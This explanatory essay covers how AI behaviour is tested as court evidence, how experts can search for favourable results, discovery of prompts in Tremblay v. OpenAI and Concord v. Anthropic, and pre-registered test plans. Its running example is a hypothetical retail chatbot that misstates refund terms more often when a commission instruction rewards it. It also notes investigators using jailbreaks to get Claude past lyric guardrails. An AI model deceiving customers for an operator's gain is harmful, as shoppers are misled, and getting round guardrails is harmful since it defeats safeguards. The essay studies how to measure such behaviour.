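# Pre-registered tests and court-appointed experts for evidence about AI behaviour

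## How AI behaviour is tested for a court and how each side can search for a favourable result

Behavioural evidence about an AI system comes from what the system outputs under known conditions. It differs from evidence about the system's internal workings, such as the numbers inside a trained model, and from the documents its developer wrote while building it. Courts need it when a dispute depends on what a system does, such as whether a hiring tool marks down older applicants or whether a sales assistant tells customers things that are untrue. In an American civil case, each party usually hires its own expert to put questions to the system and to record and count the answers.

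An expert testing a chatbot for a court case can ask it a thousand questions in an afternoon, look at the results, change the wording and start again, and the final report need not show how often this happened. Each party can therefore run many tests and show the court only the ones that help it. Researchers in medicine and psychology faced the same problem earlier and developed some remedies, and court procedure provides others.

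### A chatbot and its commission

In an invented example, an online retailer sells cameras and headphones from several suppliers, and a chatbot on its site answers shoppers' questions. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. The retailer is the operator, the company that deploys the model, and it controls the chatbot through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that shoppers never see. Only some suppliers pay the retailer a commission on each sale. In the system prompt, the retailer lists the products that earn a commission and tells the chatbot to promote them. Every product has written refund terms.

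A group of customers sues the retailer, claiming that its chatbot misstates the refund terms more often when the retailer stands to earn a commission. They say it promises sixty days, for example, when the terms allow thirty. The retailer answers that language models make mistakes, that its chatbot makes them equally often for all products, and that nobody meant to mislead anyone.

A count of wrong answers cannot settle this on its own. Suppose the chatbot misstates the terms in 6 of every 100 conversations about commission products. That could be the ordinary error rate of a language model working from long, complicated terms. The court needs a comparison, and the natural one is an incentive-variation test, in which a tester asks an AI system the same kind of question with and without a pressure or goal that would reward a false answer, then compares the rates of falsehood. Here the tester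 would ask the same questions about the same products, first with the commission instruction in the system prompt and then without it. If the rate stays at 6 in 100, the result supports the retailer's account. If it falls to 1 in 100 without the instruction, the incentive accounts for most of the misstatements, and the behaviour looks less like error and more like deception.

The test has to hold the products fixed to isolate the effect of the incentive. Comparing commission products with other products in the retailer's chat logs would mix up that effect with the effects of other differences between the products. For example, suppliers who pay commission may also write more complicated terms.

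A clear difference shows that the commission instruction changes what the chatbot outputs, but it doesn't establish intent to deceive. When a person deceives someone, they know the truth and say something false in order to be believed. The instruction might have its effect in another way, by lengthening the prompt so that the refund terms have less influence on the answer, or by making the model's prose more cheerful and accommodating, so that it is more likely to say sixty days than thirty. A tester can check the effect of length by substituting a neutral instruction of the same length, but that rules out only one alternative explanation. The test also doesn't show what anyone at the retailer knew or wanted, for which a court looks to emails, contracts and testimony. How much the missing evidence of intent matters depends on the legal claim, since fraud ordinarily requires knowledge or recklessness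 and many consumer-protection claims do not.

### The tester's choices

Before running the comparison, the tester has to choose the model version, prompts, settings, scoring rule, exclusions and statistical analysis. One complete set of these choices is a specification. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about thirty points at which a researcher who studies AI behaviour can steer the outcome, knowingly or not. Here are seven of them, applied to the chatbot.

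| Choice | What the tester decides | How it can move the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version that was live when the customers bought, or today's | An update may have cured the fault or caused it |
| Prompt wording | A vague "can I send this back?" or a precise question about day 31 | Vague questions leave more room for a wrong answer |
| Temperature | How much chance enters each reply | A low setting repeats the likeliest answer; a high one brings out rarer errors |
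| Retries | Whether to ask again after a refusal or a failed reply | The new reply may turn a blank into a misstatement, or into a correct answer |
| Parsing | How to extract a refund period from free text | "A month or two" may count as thirty days, as sixty or as neither |
| Exclusions | Which conversations to drop | Broken or off-topic replies may be commoner in one condition |
| Scoring | Every misstatement, or only those that make buying look safer | Errors against the retailer's interest count in one version and vanish in the other |

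A competent expert could defend either answer in every row. If each of the seven choices has three reasonable options, there are 3⁷, or 2,187, specifications, and few of them could be called standard.

Searching for a favourable result is harder in other kinds of research. In experiments on people, researchers must recruit and pay more participants for each new variant. Ordinary benchmarks, the exams on which developers compare their models, are cheap to rerun, but their questions and marking method are fixed. Vaccaro points out that behavioural experiments on AI have neither limit, because testing another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, and the experimenter writes the questions.

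She also measured how much the choices can change a result, using anchoring, a well-documented human bias in which a number that people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. She tested language models for it with every combination of nine models from three families, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of introducing the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 specifications. For each she computed an index on which zero means no anchoring and a positive value means that the estimates moved towards the anchor; studies of people typically give 0.3 to 0.6. Her values ranged from negative, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could have used this one exercise to report that models anchor much as people do, that they do not anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. By picking three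 models from different makers that agreed, the researcher could even have claimed that the finding held across makers.

Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether models really anchor. A litigant would have fewer specifications to choose from than she had, because the dispute determines which product is tested. But her grid still leaves 270 for a single model, and all of them would have looked respectable in an expert's report.

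Specification search means trying many specifications and reporting only those with a favourable result, whether deliberately or not. Bavli (2022), in *Credibility in Empirical Legal Analysis*, uses the older name "data fishing" and thinks that most people who do it mean no harm. In the chatbot case, for example, the customers' expert reads the first batch of answers, finds fewer misstatements than she expected, decides that her question was confusing and rewrites it. The change may well improve the test, but it is also specification search if she would have kept the original question had the answers suited her client. Beerdsen (2025), in *Unsticking Litigation Science*, adds that such flexibility usually leaves no trace. A reader of the finished report cannot tell whether a result came from the first attempt or the fifteenth.

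### The arithmetic of searching

Suppose that the commission makes no difference. The rates of misstatement in any single test will still differ a little, because the chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next. Statisticians handle this with a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. The tester fixes a significance level in advance, by convention 5%, and treats a p-value below it as evidence of an effect. A p-value below that level when no effect exists is called a false positive. At the 5% level, one in twenty tests of a nonexistent effect produces a false positive.

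A single test therefore has a 95% chance of giving no false alarm. If the customers' expert runs twenty independent tests, the chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is the remainder:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An expert who runs twenty tests where there is no real effect has a 64% chance of finding something to report, and will state the risk of error as 5%. The risk can rise this much without twenty tests. Bavli cites a 2011 experiment in which the psychologist Simmons and colleagues showed that four common kinds of freedom in analysing a study were enough to raise the false-positive rate to 61%.

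Bavli simulates prison sentences for two groups of a hundred offenders. Both groups have the same average, 24, and the ordinary test for a difference gives a p-value of 0.965, so there is almost no evidence that they differ. But the first group contains a few very long sentences, and researchers often limit the effect of such outliers by lowering the highest values to a cut-off. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the p-value drops to 0.43. At the 95th it is 0.0419, and at the 90th it is 0.0005, which most readers would take for overwhelming evidence. Only the outlier rule changed between these tests, and adjusting outliers this way is standard procedure. A side could search for a favourable result in the same way by varying the exclusions in the chatbot table.

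The retailer can also search for a favourable result, and its task is easier because it only needs a test that finds no significant difference, not proof that commission makes the chatbot more accurate. Suppose the effect is real and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, a common target in research design. If the retailer runs twenty independent tests, the chance that at least one misses the effect is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

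The size of the reported effect shifts too. The standard error of an estimate measures how far it typically strays from the truth by chance. If an expert makes twenty independent, normally distributed estimates of an effect that is really zero, the highest of them will lie on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. By symmetry the lowest will lie 1.87 below. Let the customers' expert report the highest of her twenty and the retailer's expert the lowest of his, and the two reports will differ on average by

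2 × 1.87 ≈ 3.7 standard errors

about a quantity on which, in truth, there is nothing to disagree. If the standard error is two percentage points, the customers' expert will typically tell the court that commission raises the rate of misstatement by nearly four points, and the retailer's expert that it lowers the rate by the same amount.

Both figures assume independent tests, which are rare in practice. Results from twenty analyses of the same batch of answers tend to be positively correlated, as do results from twenty batches with similar prompts, though less strongly. This correlation makes searching for a favourable result less effective. If every pair of a party's estimates has the same correlation ρ, the average gap between the two reports is 3.7 × √(1 − ρ) standard errors, which is about 2.6 at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.2 at 0.9. The chance of at least one false positive in twenty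 tests, each looking for an effect in the party's favoured direction, falls from 64% to roughly 34% at a correlation of 0.5 and 14% at 0.9. With perfect correlation, the twenty tests are equivalent to one, so the average gap is zero and the chance of a false positive is 5%.

Correlation between attempts therefore gives some protection, but less for AI than for most evidence. An expert with access to a chatbot can generate new answers for each attempt, whereas one with a fixed set of hospital records can only reanalyse the same records.

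Collecting more answers is also easy, and it shrinks the standard error and with it the size of any gap that chance alone produces. But each test still has a 5% false-positive rate, and real differences between specifications remain. Bavli distinguishes two kinds of stability. A result may hold up when someone repeats the same method on new data, yet disappear when someone uses a slightly different and equally sensible method. In an experiment he ran with a colleague on jury awards, one of eight ways of measuring the outcome showed that a certain kind of evidence lowered the awards, while the other seven showed no change or an increase.

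In the chatbot case this is probably the greater danger. Suppose the chatbot makes more misstatements when commission is at stake if it is asked the vague question about sending things back, but not if it is asked the precise question about day 31. Both findings are true and would persist over ten thousand repetitions. An expert who reported only one of them would describe the test accurately but mislead the court about the chatbot. The wide spread in Vaccaro's simulation raises the same concern, because the differences between her specifications may not have been noise.

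### Why both sides search, and why the results do not cancel out

In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, each of two players does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Bavli argues that opposing experts are in this position. Suppose the customers' expert picks one sensible specification and runs it once. The retailer's expert could then gain an edge by searching for a specification that favours his client. If he does, she would have done better to search too, because her single result has to compete with his selected one. So both search, and the trial becomes an argument about method between two experts who each know which method favours their client. The jurors know who pays each witness, so they trust neither and choose between them on other grounds, such as which one spoke more confidently.

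The label fits a little loosely, because one party's gain in the verdict is the other's loss, so they cannot both do worse there. Both do lose the money they spend on searching and the ability to persuade anyone with a sound test. The party in the right and the court lose most. Bavli grants that the model may be too simple. He still holds the more modest view, which needs no game theory, that the mere opportunity to search gives jurors good reason to discount an honest expert along with the rest.

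A court cannot rely on two slanted reports to correct each other. In the arithmetic above, the midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates is zero on average, which is the right answer, but only because both experts ran twenty tests of equal quality. If the customers' expert ran fifty and the retailer's expert five, the midpoint would average about half a standard error above zero, favouring the side that ran more tests. The court does not know how many tests each expert ran, and it cannot assume that the reasonable specifications spread evenly around the truth.

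The problem is worse when experts report only whether they found a significant difference, and not how large it was. Suppose each side runs twenty independent tests and reports a result that favours it. If the commission has no effect, the customers' expert has a 64% chance of finding a significant result, and the retailer's expert is almost certain to find a null one. If the effect is real and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, the customers' expert is almost certain to find a significant result, and the retailer's expert has a 99% chance of finding a null one. The court is therefore only about one and a half times as likely to receive this pair of conflicting reports if the customers are right as if they are wrong. A significant result from a single test specified in advance would be sixteen times as likely (80% against 5%).

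A party can also get a favourable result by interviewing experts until one supports its case. No expert has to be asked to search for that result, and each may be scrupulous. Richard Posner, a former federal appeals judge whom Bavli quotes, compared a lawyer who hires the twentieth expert he interviews with a researcher who runs twenty statistical tests and reports the only one that worked.

### What Rule 702 requires

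In US federal courts, the main check on all this is *Rule 702* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. Code, 2023), which sets the reliability standard for expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury decide the facts, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. To judge reliability, courts draw on the factors the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), including whether the technique can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among scientists. Rule-makers added the "more likely than not" wording in December 2023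 because many courts had been leaving juries to decide whether an expert had a sufficient basis and had applied the method reliably.

Rule 702 applies to the chatbot case because an expert would present the tests. Judge Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, confirms that it applies when a testifying expert relies on AI to reach a conclusion. The committee he chairs has also drafted a Rule 707, which would extend similar requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. In May 2026 the committee decided to study a revised draft further before recommending anything.

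Specification search should matter under Rule 702, because an expert who reports an error rate of 5% after twenty attempts has reported the wrong rate. Beerdsen argues that the *Daubert* factors on error and acceptance give judges ample room to ask about it, but they seldom do. In the litigation over the weedkiller Roundup, Monsanto objected that an opposing expert had manipulated data to reach statistical significance. The court admitted the testimony, partly because the expert had also relied on other data. But in a case about the drug Lipitor, a South Carolina federal judge excluded an analysis by an expert who had tried at least five statistical models without naming one in advance. Beerdsen knows of no court that routinely requires experts to write a study plan beforehand.

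Rule 702 sets a threshold that more than one method can meet. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Code, finding one expert reliable does not make a contradictory expert unreliable, and reliability is a lower standard than correctness. Both chatbot experts could therefore satisfy a careful judge. Each would present a defensible prompt, a defensible scoring rule and a correct calculation, but the defect would lie in the tests they did not mention.

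Four safeguards limit each side's ability to search for a favourable result. Pre-registration means recording a test plan, with a verifiable date, before the results exist, so that later changes to the plan can be detected. Vaccaro has written a pre-registration template for AI experiments, and Bavli a framework for expert witnesses. An agreed prompt set is a set of test inputs that both parties accept, or that the court fixes after hearing both, so neither side can pick the wording that suits it. A held-out scenario is a test situation that the parties, or at least the developer, do not see until the test runs, so the developer cannot prepare the system for it. A neutral tester is a person or body that designs or runs the test for the court rather than for a party. Federal judges can appoint one as an expert witness under Rule 706.

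## What each side must disclose about tests it does not use

The simplest way to prevent selective reporting would be to make each side disclose every test it ran. In US civil cases, a process called discovery lets each party demand relevant documents and answers from the other before trial, except for material prepared for the lawsuit itself. Most tests that a litigant runs on a chatbot fall under that exception. Whether the other side sees them depends on who ran them and how the party uses the results.

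### What one successful prompt proves

Suppose the customers attach to their complaint a transcript in which the retailer's chatbot promises sixty days for a refund. The transcript proves that the chatbot can make this mistake, but not how often it does. If the chatbot misstates the terms in one conversation in a hundred, a tester who holds 300 conversations has a 95% chance of getting at least one misstatement (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the rate is only one in a thousand, the tester can still get the same chance by holding 3,000 conversations.

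For some claims, one success is enough. A music publisher, for example, may need only one faithful copy to show that a model can reproduce a song. The customers' claim, however, is about two rates, with commission and without, and each rate needs a denominator, the total number of attempts. The wording of the attempts also matters, because an investigator who needed twenty coaxing messages to get the promise of sixty days has learned little about what ordinary shoppers were told.

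### Fact and opinion work product

The Supreme Court first protected lawyers' trial preparation in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). The federal rules now protect work product, which means documents and other things that a party or its representatives prepare in anticipation of litigation. Fact work product records facts gathered for the case, such as an investigator's log. Opinion work product contains a lawyer's mental impressions, conclusions or legal theories. *Uncharted Waters* (Zolner and Farrior, 2025) explains that an opponent can obtain fact work product by showing substantial need and undue hardship in getting the equivalent elsewhere. To obtain opinion work product, the opponent must show that the lawyer's impressions are themselves at issue and that the need is compelling.

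A party can also lose the protection by using the material (waiver). Someone who shows the court the helpful part of an investigation may have to show the opponent the rest. Waiver can extend to all fact work product on the same subject, but it is much narrower for opinion work product.

A test prompt is both a record of what someone typed into an AI system and a lawyer's idea about how to get a damaging answer. Two judges in the same case disagreed about which description should prevail.

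### Tremblay v. OpenAI

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors including Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman claimed that OpenAI had copied their books to train ChatGPT. Their lawyers asked ChatGPT to summarise the books and attached the results to the complaint, arguing that summaries so accurate must come from copied text. OpenAI called these examples cherry-picked and asked for the account settings, every prompt and output from the testing (including failures), and any documentation of the process. The authors offered only the full exchanges behind the examples in the complaint.

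Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ruled for OpenAI in June 2024. (Magistrate judges decide many pre-trial disputes in federal courts, subject to review by a district judge.) eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced, Court Rules* (2024) quotes his reasoning. He thought that the settings and negative results were closer to "bare facts" than to legal opinion, and that even if they revealed some of the lawyers' thinking, the authors had waived protection by putting so many of their results in the complaint. He also rejected the suggestion that OpenAI could question ChatGPT itself, because it could not reproduce the authors' results without the settings and exact wording.

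In August 2024 the district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, reversed the order. She held that the prompts were opinion work product because counsel had written them and they contained counsel's ideas about how to interrogate ChatGPT. The broad waiver that Illman had applied was for fact work product. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* reports that Martínez-Olguín found OpenAI had shown neither that counsel's impressions were at issue nor that its need was compelling. Illman had found only that the negative results would probably help OpenAI understand the positive ones, which was not enough. According to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026), the plaintiffs still had to disclose the prompts and outputs behind the results they had pleaded.

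Her ruling does not resolve OpenAI's statistical complaint. No matter who wrote the prompts, nobody can judge the accurate summaries without knowing how many attempts failed. But OpenAI had asked for the prompts and outputs, and the number of failures alone would have revealed far less of the lawyers' thinking. The authors also said they would prove their case with other evidence, so the summaries might never have reached a jury. Both points came up again in the next case, with a different result.

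### Concord v. Anthropic

In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing the developer of the chatbot Claude over song lyrics. Their evidence includes lyrics that their own investigators got Claude to produce, some after Anthropic had introduced guardrails meant to stop such outputs. Anthropic wanted to know how hard the investigators had tried to get the lyrics. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen ruled on the question repeatedly during 2025 and granted Anthropic more disclosure as the publishers' plans for trial became clearer.

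Anthropic first asked the publishers for everything from their tests. In her May 2025 *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, van Keulen agreed with the *Tremblay* reversal that unused prompts and settings were work product. The publishers had waived some protection by relying on their successful attempts, and had already handed over 4,659 records of those, but a waiver has to be closely tailored to what the opponent needs. Anthropic argued that the publishers could not call lyrics easy to obtain if each success had taken hundreds of failures. Van Keulen replied that the publishers had so far cited their outputs only as examples, and that it was unclear how they meant to prove ease of use. She refused the request as too broad but left Anthropic free to make a narrower one.

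By October 2025, the publishers had said that they would use their investigators' results to show that the guardrails failed. Magistrate Judge van Keulen held that fairness then entitled Anthropic to evidence of the times the guardrails had worked. Both sides quote this passage in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025). She ordered the publishers to disclose numbers but left the prompts protected. Anthropic had given the publishers a random sample of five million exchanges with Claude, some of which came from the publishers' own testing. The publishers had to disclose how many exchanges were theirs, how many of those had produced lyrics, and how many had triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed. In November she ordered the same three counts for a separate set of about 15,000 records that Anthropic had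 found by keyword search. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025) reports that she did not let Anthropic ask about the numbers in depositions, the sworn interviews that lawyers hold before trial.

In December she went further and separated the tests the publishers ran after suing from those they ran before. They had to produce every prompt and output their investigators and client witnesses had used in the post-suit investigation, including failures, but only counts for the pre-suit investigation.

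The difference lay in what the publishers wanted each investigation to prove. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* gives the fullest account. The publishers planned to call witnesses to testify that they had obtained lyrics, despite the guardrails, with prompts anyone could write. To cross-examine them, Anthropic needed to compare the successful prompts with the failures, and to see whether the investigators had used jailbreaks (wording designed to defeat a model's safeguards) and whether ordinary users would write anything similar. The publishers meant to use the pre-suit investigation mainly to show ease of use and wilful infringement. Van Keulen thought the wording of failed prompts mattered less there than whether any prompt had worked, and that the ratio of successes to failures would be enough for cross-examination.

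Her reasoning is more convincing for wilfulness than for ease of use. If half the pre-suit prompts produced lyrics but all were elaborate jailbreaks, the success rate would suggest that lyrics were easy to get, even though the need for such prompts would suggest they were hard to get.

She still considered lawyers' prompts opinion work product. Cox and Dabdoub (2026) explain in *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* that prompts written by lawyers stayed protected if no testifying witness used them, but had to be produced if the lawyers gave them to investigators or client witnesses. The publishers waived protection by deciding to present the testing to the jury through witnesses. The authors in *Tremblay* had made no such decision. The customers in the chatbot case would be closer to the publishers, because their claim depends on measured rates and someone has to testify about the measurement.

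Neither case binds judges elsewhere, and the rulings of 2026 have mostly dealt with related questions. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) finds that the outcome depends mainly on who wrote the prompts, why, and under what terms of service. In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York judge refused to protect 31 documents that a criminal defendant had made with a public AI tool without his lawyers' direction. A Michigan court did protect the AI-assisted work of a plaintiff who was representing herself. Both litigants were using AI to prepare a case, not testing it. The May 2026 ruling in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* may be the most useful for the chatbot dispute. An expert witness had used AI prompts to select documents for analysis, and the court held that the other side could see the prompts because they were part of his method.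 An expert who uses prompts to test a chatbot should probably get no more protection than that.

### Rehearsal through experts who never testify

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats experts differently according to whether they will testify. A hired expert who will testify must write a report that includes the facts or data the expert considered. The rule protects the expert's drafts and most exchanges with the lawyers, but not the expert's tests. According to the drafters' notes from 2010, an opponent can obtain the testing records and ask about other analyses the expert might have run. So if the customers' expert tried fifteen versions of her question, the retailer can find out by asking.

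When a party hires an expert only to help it prepare its case, the opponent ordinarily cannot discover what the expert knows or thinks unless exceptional circumstances make it impracticable to get the same information another way. The usual example is a physical test that destroyed the only specimen. A litigant could argue that the same exception applies if the developer has withdrawn the version of an AI model that customers used and only the other side's consultant tested it before then.

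Because of this rule, a party can run many tests in private and present only the one that helps its case. For example, the customers' lawyer could hire a consultant who tries 270 specifications on the chatbot and finds one vague question that produces a large difference between commission and no commission. The lawyer could then hire a second expert and suggest that question to her without sharing the consultant's data. She runs one test and reports it accurately. The retailer can discover that the lawyer supplied the question, if the second expert relied on it, but cannot discover the other 269 specifications. The retailer can also search privately for a wording that makes the difference disappear.

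Rehearsal of this kind does not make a false positive more likely, provided that the second expert collects new answers. If commission has no effect under any wording, her single test still has only a 5% chance of a false positive, however long the consultant searched, because a lucky result does not carry over to new conversations. But real differences between specifications, such as one between vague and precise questions, do carry over. The lawyer then knows in advance which question to give the expert, and the court receives a sound answer to a question that one side chose because it expected that answer.

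Hiring several experts and presenting only the one with the best result is worse, because nobody repeats the winning test. Jonah Gelbach, a law professor, calls this practice expert mining in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure* (2014). If five honest experts each run one independent test of a nonexistent effect, there is a 23% chance that at least one appears to find it, and that expert can truthfully swear to having run only one test. Bavli proposes that experts attest that they designed their study before analysing its results, but this would cover only the signer's own work. Bavli also observes that many people in litigation accept the search for favourable results as a natural part of an adversarial system.

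### How much disclosure would help

Posner proposed that lawyers disclose every expert they approached before choosing one. A jury would then know whether a party's witness was its first choice or its twentieth. But lawyers turn experts away for many reasons, including fees, conflicts of interest and a poor manner in the witness box, and a list of names does not show which experts found unhelpful results. When the evidence concerns AI, the list is also a poor measure of how much a party searched for a favourable result, because a consultant who ran a thousand specifications would still appear as one name.

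If each side had to disclose every expert's report, the court would see the results of tests that side chose not to use. But lawyers would also have a reason to ask consultants for their findings by telephone, or to stop them before they wrote anything down. Careful lawyers might consult fewer experts and bring weaker tests to court.

Disclosing only counts of tests would reveal less of a party's strategy than fuller disclosure, and a court could use the counts directly. If an expert reports the best of twenty tests, the judge can require a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.0025, instead of 0.05. This adjustment, called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the tests are correlated. When they are correlated, though, it makes real effects harder to detect than necessary. Each side has to report how many of its tests found a significant difference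 as well as how many it ran. If the retailer reports one test that found no significant difference, the court needs to know whether its other nineteen found one.

Counts can mislead as well. The publishers in *Concord* objected that the 15,000 records came from a targeted search, not a random sample, so a success rate calculated from them would not describe Claude's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic replied that the publishers could explain this to the jury. That seems right, but a party can also inflate its denominator with prompts that were never likely to succeed. Someone also has to decide whether a conversation of twenty messages is one attempt or twenty, and how to count doubtful results. The publishers and Anthropic disagreed, for example, about lyrics that Claude had partly made up. In December van Keulen ordered separate counts of positive results, disputed results, guardrail interventions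 and other harmless outputs, and accepted that the sorting would be partly subjective.

There are serious reasons to protect the prompts themselves. Federal rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sue, and testing the chatbot is part of that inquiry. If lawyers had to give the other side every failed prompt, they would have reason to test less before filing. The opponent would also benefit from work it had not done, a concern that goes back to *Hickman*. In *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), a federal appeals court protected a lawyer's selection of documents, though the documents themselves were not protected, because the selection revealed what he thought important. A list of discarded prompts reveals much the same thing. A developer who receives the list could also correct those particular answers and then demonstrate a system that passes.

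How much an opponent needs the prompts also depends on what it can do without them. Illman was right that OpenAI could not reproduce the authors' tests without the settings, but a developer can measure for itself how often its model does something, probably better than any plaintiff can. Its records may also contain the plaintiff's tests. Anthropic asked for the publishers' usernames to pick out their prompts in its own data, but van Keulen ordered counts instead. Customers suing a retailer have no comparable access to the retailer's tests.

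Complete disclosure is therefore reasonable for anyone who testifies about testing, because they are asking the court to rely on their method. For tests that only lawyers and consultants ran, disclosing the number of tests with each outcome is probably the best compromise. It would expose most of the searching with little harm to strategy. The *Concord* orders come close to this arrangement for a party's investigators, but they do not remove the protection for experts who never testify. Removing it would require a change to Rule 26 or an agreement between the parties.

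### The developer's own unpublished tests

Companies that build or deploy AI systems run many tests that they never publish. The work-product rule protects this material from disclosure only if it was prepared because of litigation. In the federal appeals court that covers California, a document made for two purposes qualifies if, in the circumstances, it would not have existed in substantially similar form without the prospect of a lawsuit. A developer's routine evaluation before releasing a model does not qualify, because the developer would have run it anyway. A comparison that its lawyers commissioned after receiving a complaint probably would.

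Trade secrecy does not normally keep routine tests out of discovery, but it can limit who can read them. In her May order in *Concord*, van Keulen let Anthropic restrict its training datasets and detailed usage figures to the opposing lawyers, but she required it to move less detailed statistics to a lower level of confidentiality.

In the chatbot case, the most valuable test may be one the retailer ran to increase sales. Online shops often show two versions of a page or feature to different customers and compare the revenue. If the retailer tried its chatbot with and without the commission instruction, it has already run most of an incentive-variation test on real shoppers, and only needs to score the saved conversations for misstatements. The customers could demand these records and subpoena the developer of the underlying model for its own evaluations.

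Before the customers could ask for the tests, they would have to suspect that the tests existed. At the start of a federal case, a party must volunteer only the material it may use to support its own side, so the retailer could leave an unfavourable comparison unmentioned until someone asked. The customers could question a representative whom the retailer must prepare to speak for it, but how much they learned would depend on how well the representative was prepared. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI found that one such representative had not been properly prepared and that his answers, with the lawyers' objections, had frustrated the examination.

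The fairness principle from *Concord* should apply to companies too. If the retailer's witness testifies that internal testing found misstatements in only 1% of conversations, the customers should be able to see the runs that gave other figures, even if the retailer's lawyers commissioned them. The lawyers' tests stay protected as long as the retailer keeps them out of evidence. A company that fears what a comparison might show therefore has a reason to have its lawyers commission it, or not to run it at all, which would leave no results to disclose.

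## Writing and fixing a test plan before the results exist

Disclosure rules apply after the tests, when each side already knows which results it likes. Pre-registration limits the tester's choices earlier by requiring them to commit to a plan before collecting any results.

If a plan is vague, testers can still make most of their choices after seeing the results. The philosopher Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, quotes a standard from Wicherts and colleagues, under which a plan should cover every step from the hypothesis to the final report, allow only one reading of each step, and rule out any further steps. Few real plans come close, but the standard suggests a check. If two competent people could read a line of the plan and run different tests, the line needs more detail.

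### What the plan has to fix

The plan starts with the hypothesis and its direction. In the chatbot case, the customers would write that the commission instruction raises the rate at which the chatbot misstates refund terms. The retailer's hypothesis is harder to write, because no test can prove that two rates are exactly equal, and a small test will usually miss a difference even if one exists. The retailer should therefore state in its plan the largest difference it would treat as negligible, perhaps one percentage point, and claim equality only if the results rule out anything larger. Maziarz describes "null-hacking", in which researchers steer a study towards a statistically insignificant result because they want one, and a defendant has the same motive.

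The plan then states the exact model version and the access route. Under Vaccaro's template, a researcher gives the full identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4", with the date of access and the version of the API, the interface through which other programs reach the model. The date matters because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. The access route matters because a tester who reaches the model through the developer's API bypasses the retailer's system prompt, its filters and the stored refund documents that the chatbot uses. The customers bought through the website, so their expert should either test there or list each of these parts and show that their test copy matches.

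The prompts go into the plan word for word, including the system prompt, any worked examples and any earlier messages in the conversation. A summary such as "questions about refunds" would let the tester choose between a vague question and a precise one after seeing the answers. The plan also records the settings, including temperature, maximum reply length, time limits and the number of retries. People seldom record such details unless they have to. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 published results of AI tests and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic item needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside tester both reported on the same test, the outside testers filled in 16.6% of these items and the developers filled in none.

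The number of runs calls for a calculation. Suppose the tester compares two rates, p₁ and p₂, at a 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the conversations are independent, the number needed in each condition is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the commission instruction raises the misstatement rate from 1% to 6%, about 210 conversations in each condition are enough to detect the increase. A rise from 3% to 6% needs about 750, and a rise from 5% to 6% needs more than 8,000. A retailer that planned only 200 per condition would probably miss all but a large effect, and the customers could object to that number before the test ran.

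The plan also has to specify when the tester will stop collecting data. An expert who checks the p-value after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, has about a 14% chance of a false positive. Statisticians have stricter thresholds for repeated checks, but the tester has to choose one in advance.

Scoring needs a written rule and a named scorer. The rule settles in advance whether "a month or two" counts as a misstatement. Human scorers should not know which condition a reply came from. When there are thousands of replies, another language model commonly does the scoring. In that case, Vaccaro asks researchers to commit to the scoring prompt, the scorer's exact version, and a procedure for disagreements and for replies the scorer refuses to mark. Such scorers have their own biases, and their marks can change between versions.

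How a test counts refusals can decide the case. Suppose that with the commission instruction, the chatbot misstates the terms in 100 of 1,000 conversations and never declines to answer. Without the instruction, it misstates them in 60 of 1,000 and declines in 400. Over all conversations, the error rates are 10% and 6%, a clear difference, but over conversations with an answer, both are 10%. Both calculations are reasonable, since the first measures what happens to shoppers and the second measures how accurate the answers are. A tester who chooses between them after seeing the results can therefore choose the verdict. Excluding broken or off-topic replies raises the same problem, so the plan needs a rule for refusals and for each kind of exclusion.

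Finally, the tester names one primary outcome, the statistical analysis and the threshold for a decision. Anything else goes into the report as secondary or exploratory, which means it may suggest a hypothesis but does not test one. Vaccaro points out that the plan need not rely on a significance test. The tester can instead commit to estimating the size of the effect with a margin of error, and a judge may learn more from "between two and five percentage points" than from "significant". The plan should also state which result would count against the party paying for the test, because an expert will find that hardest to write after seeing the results.

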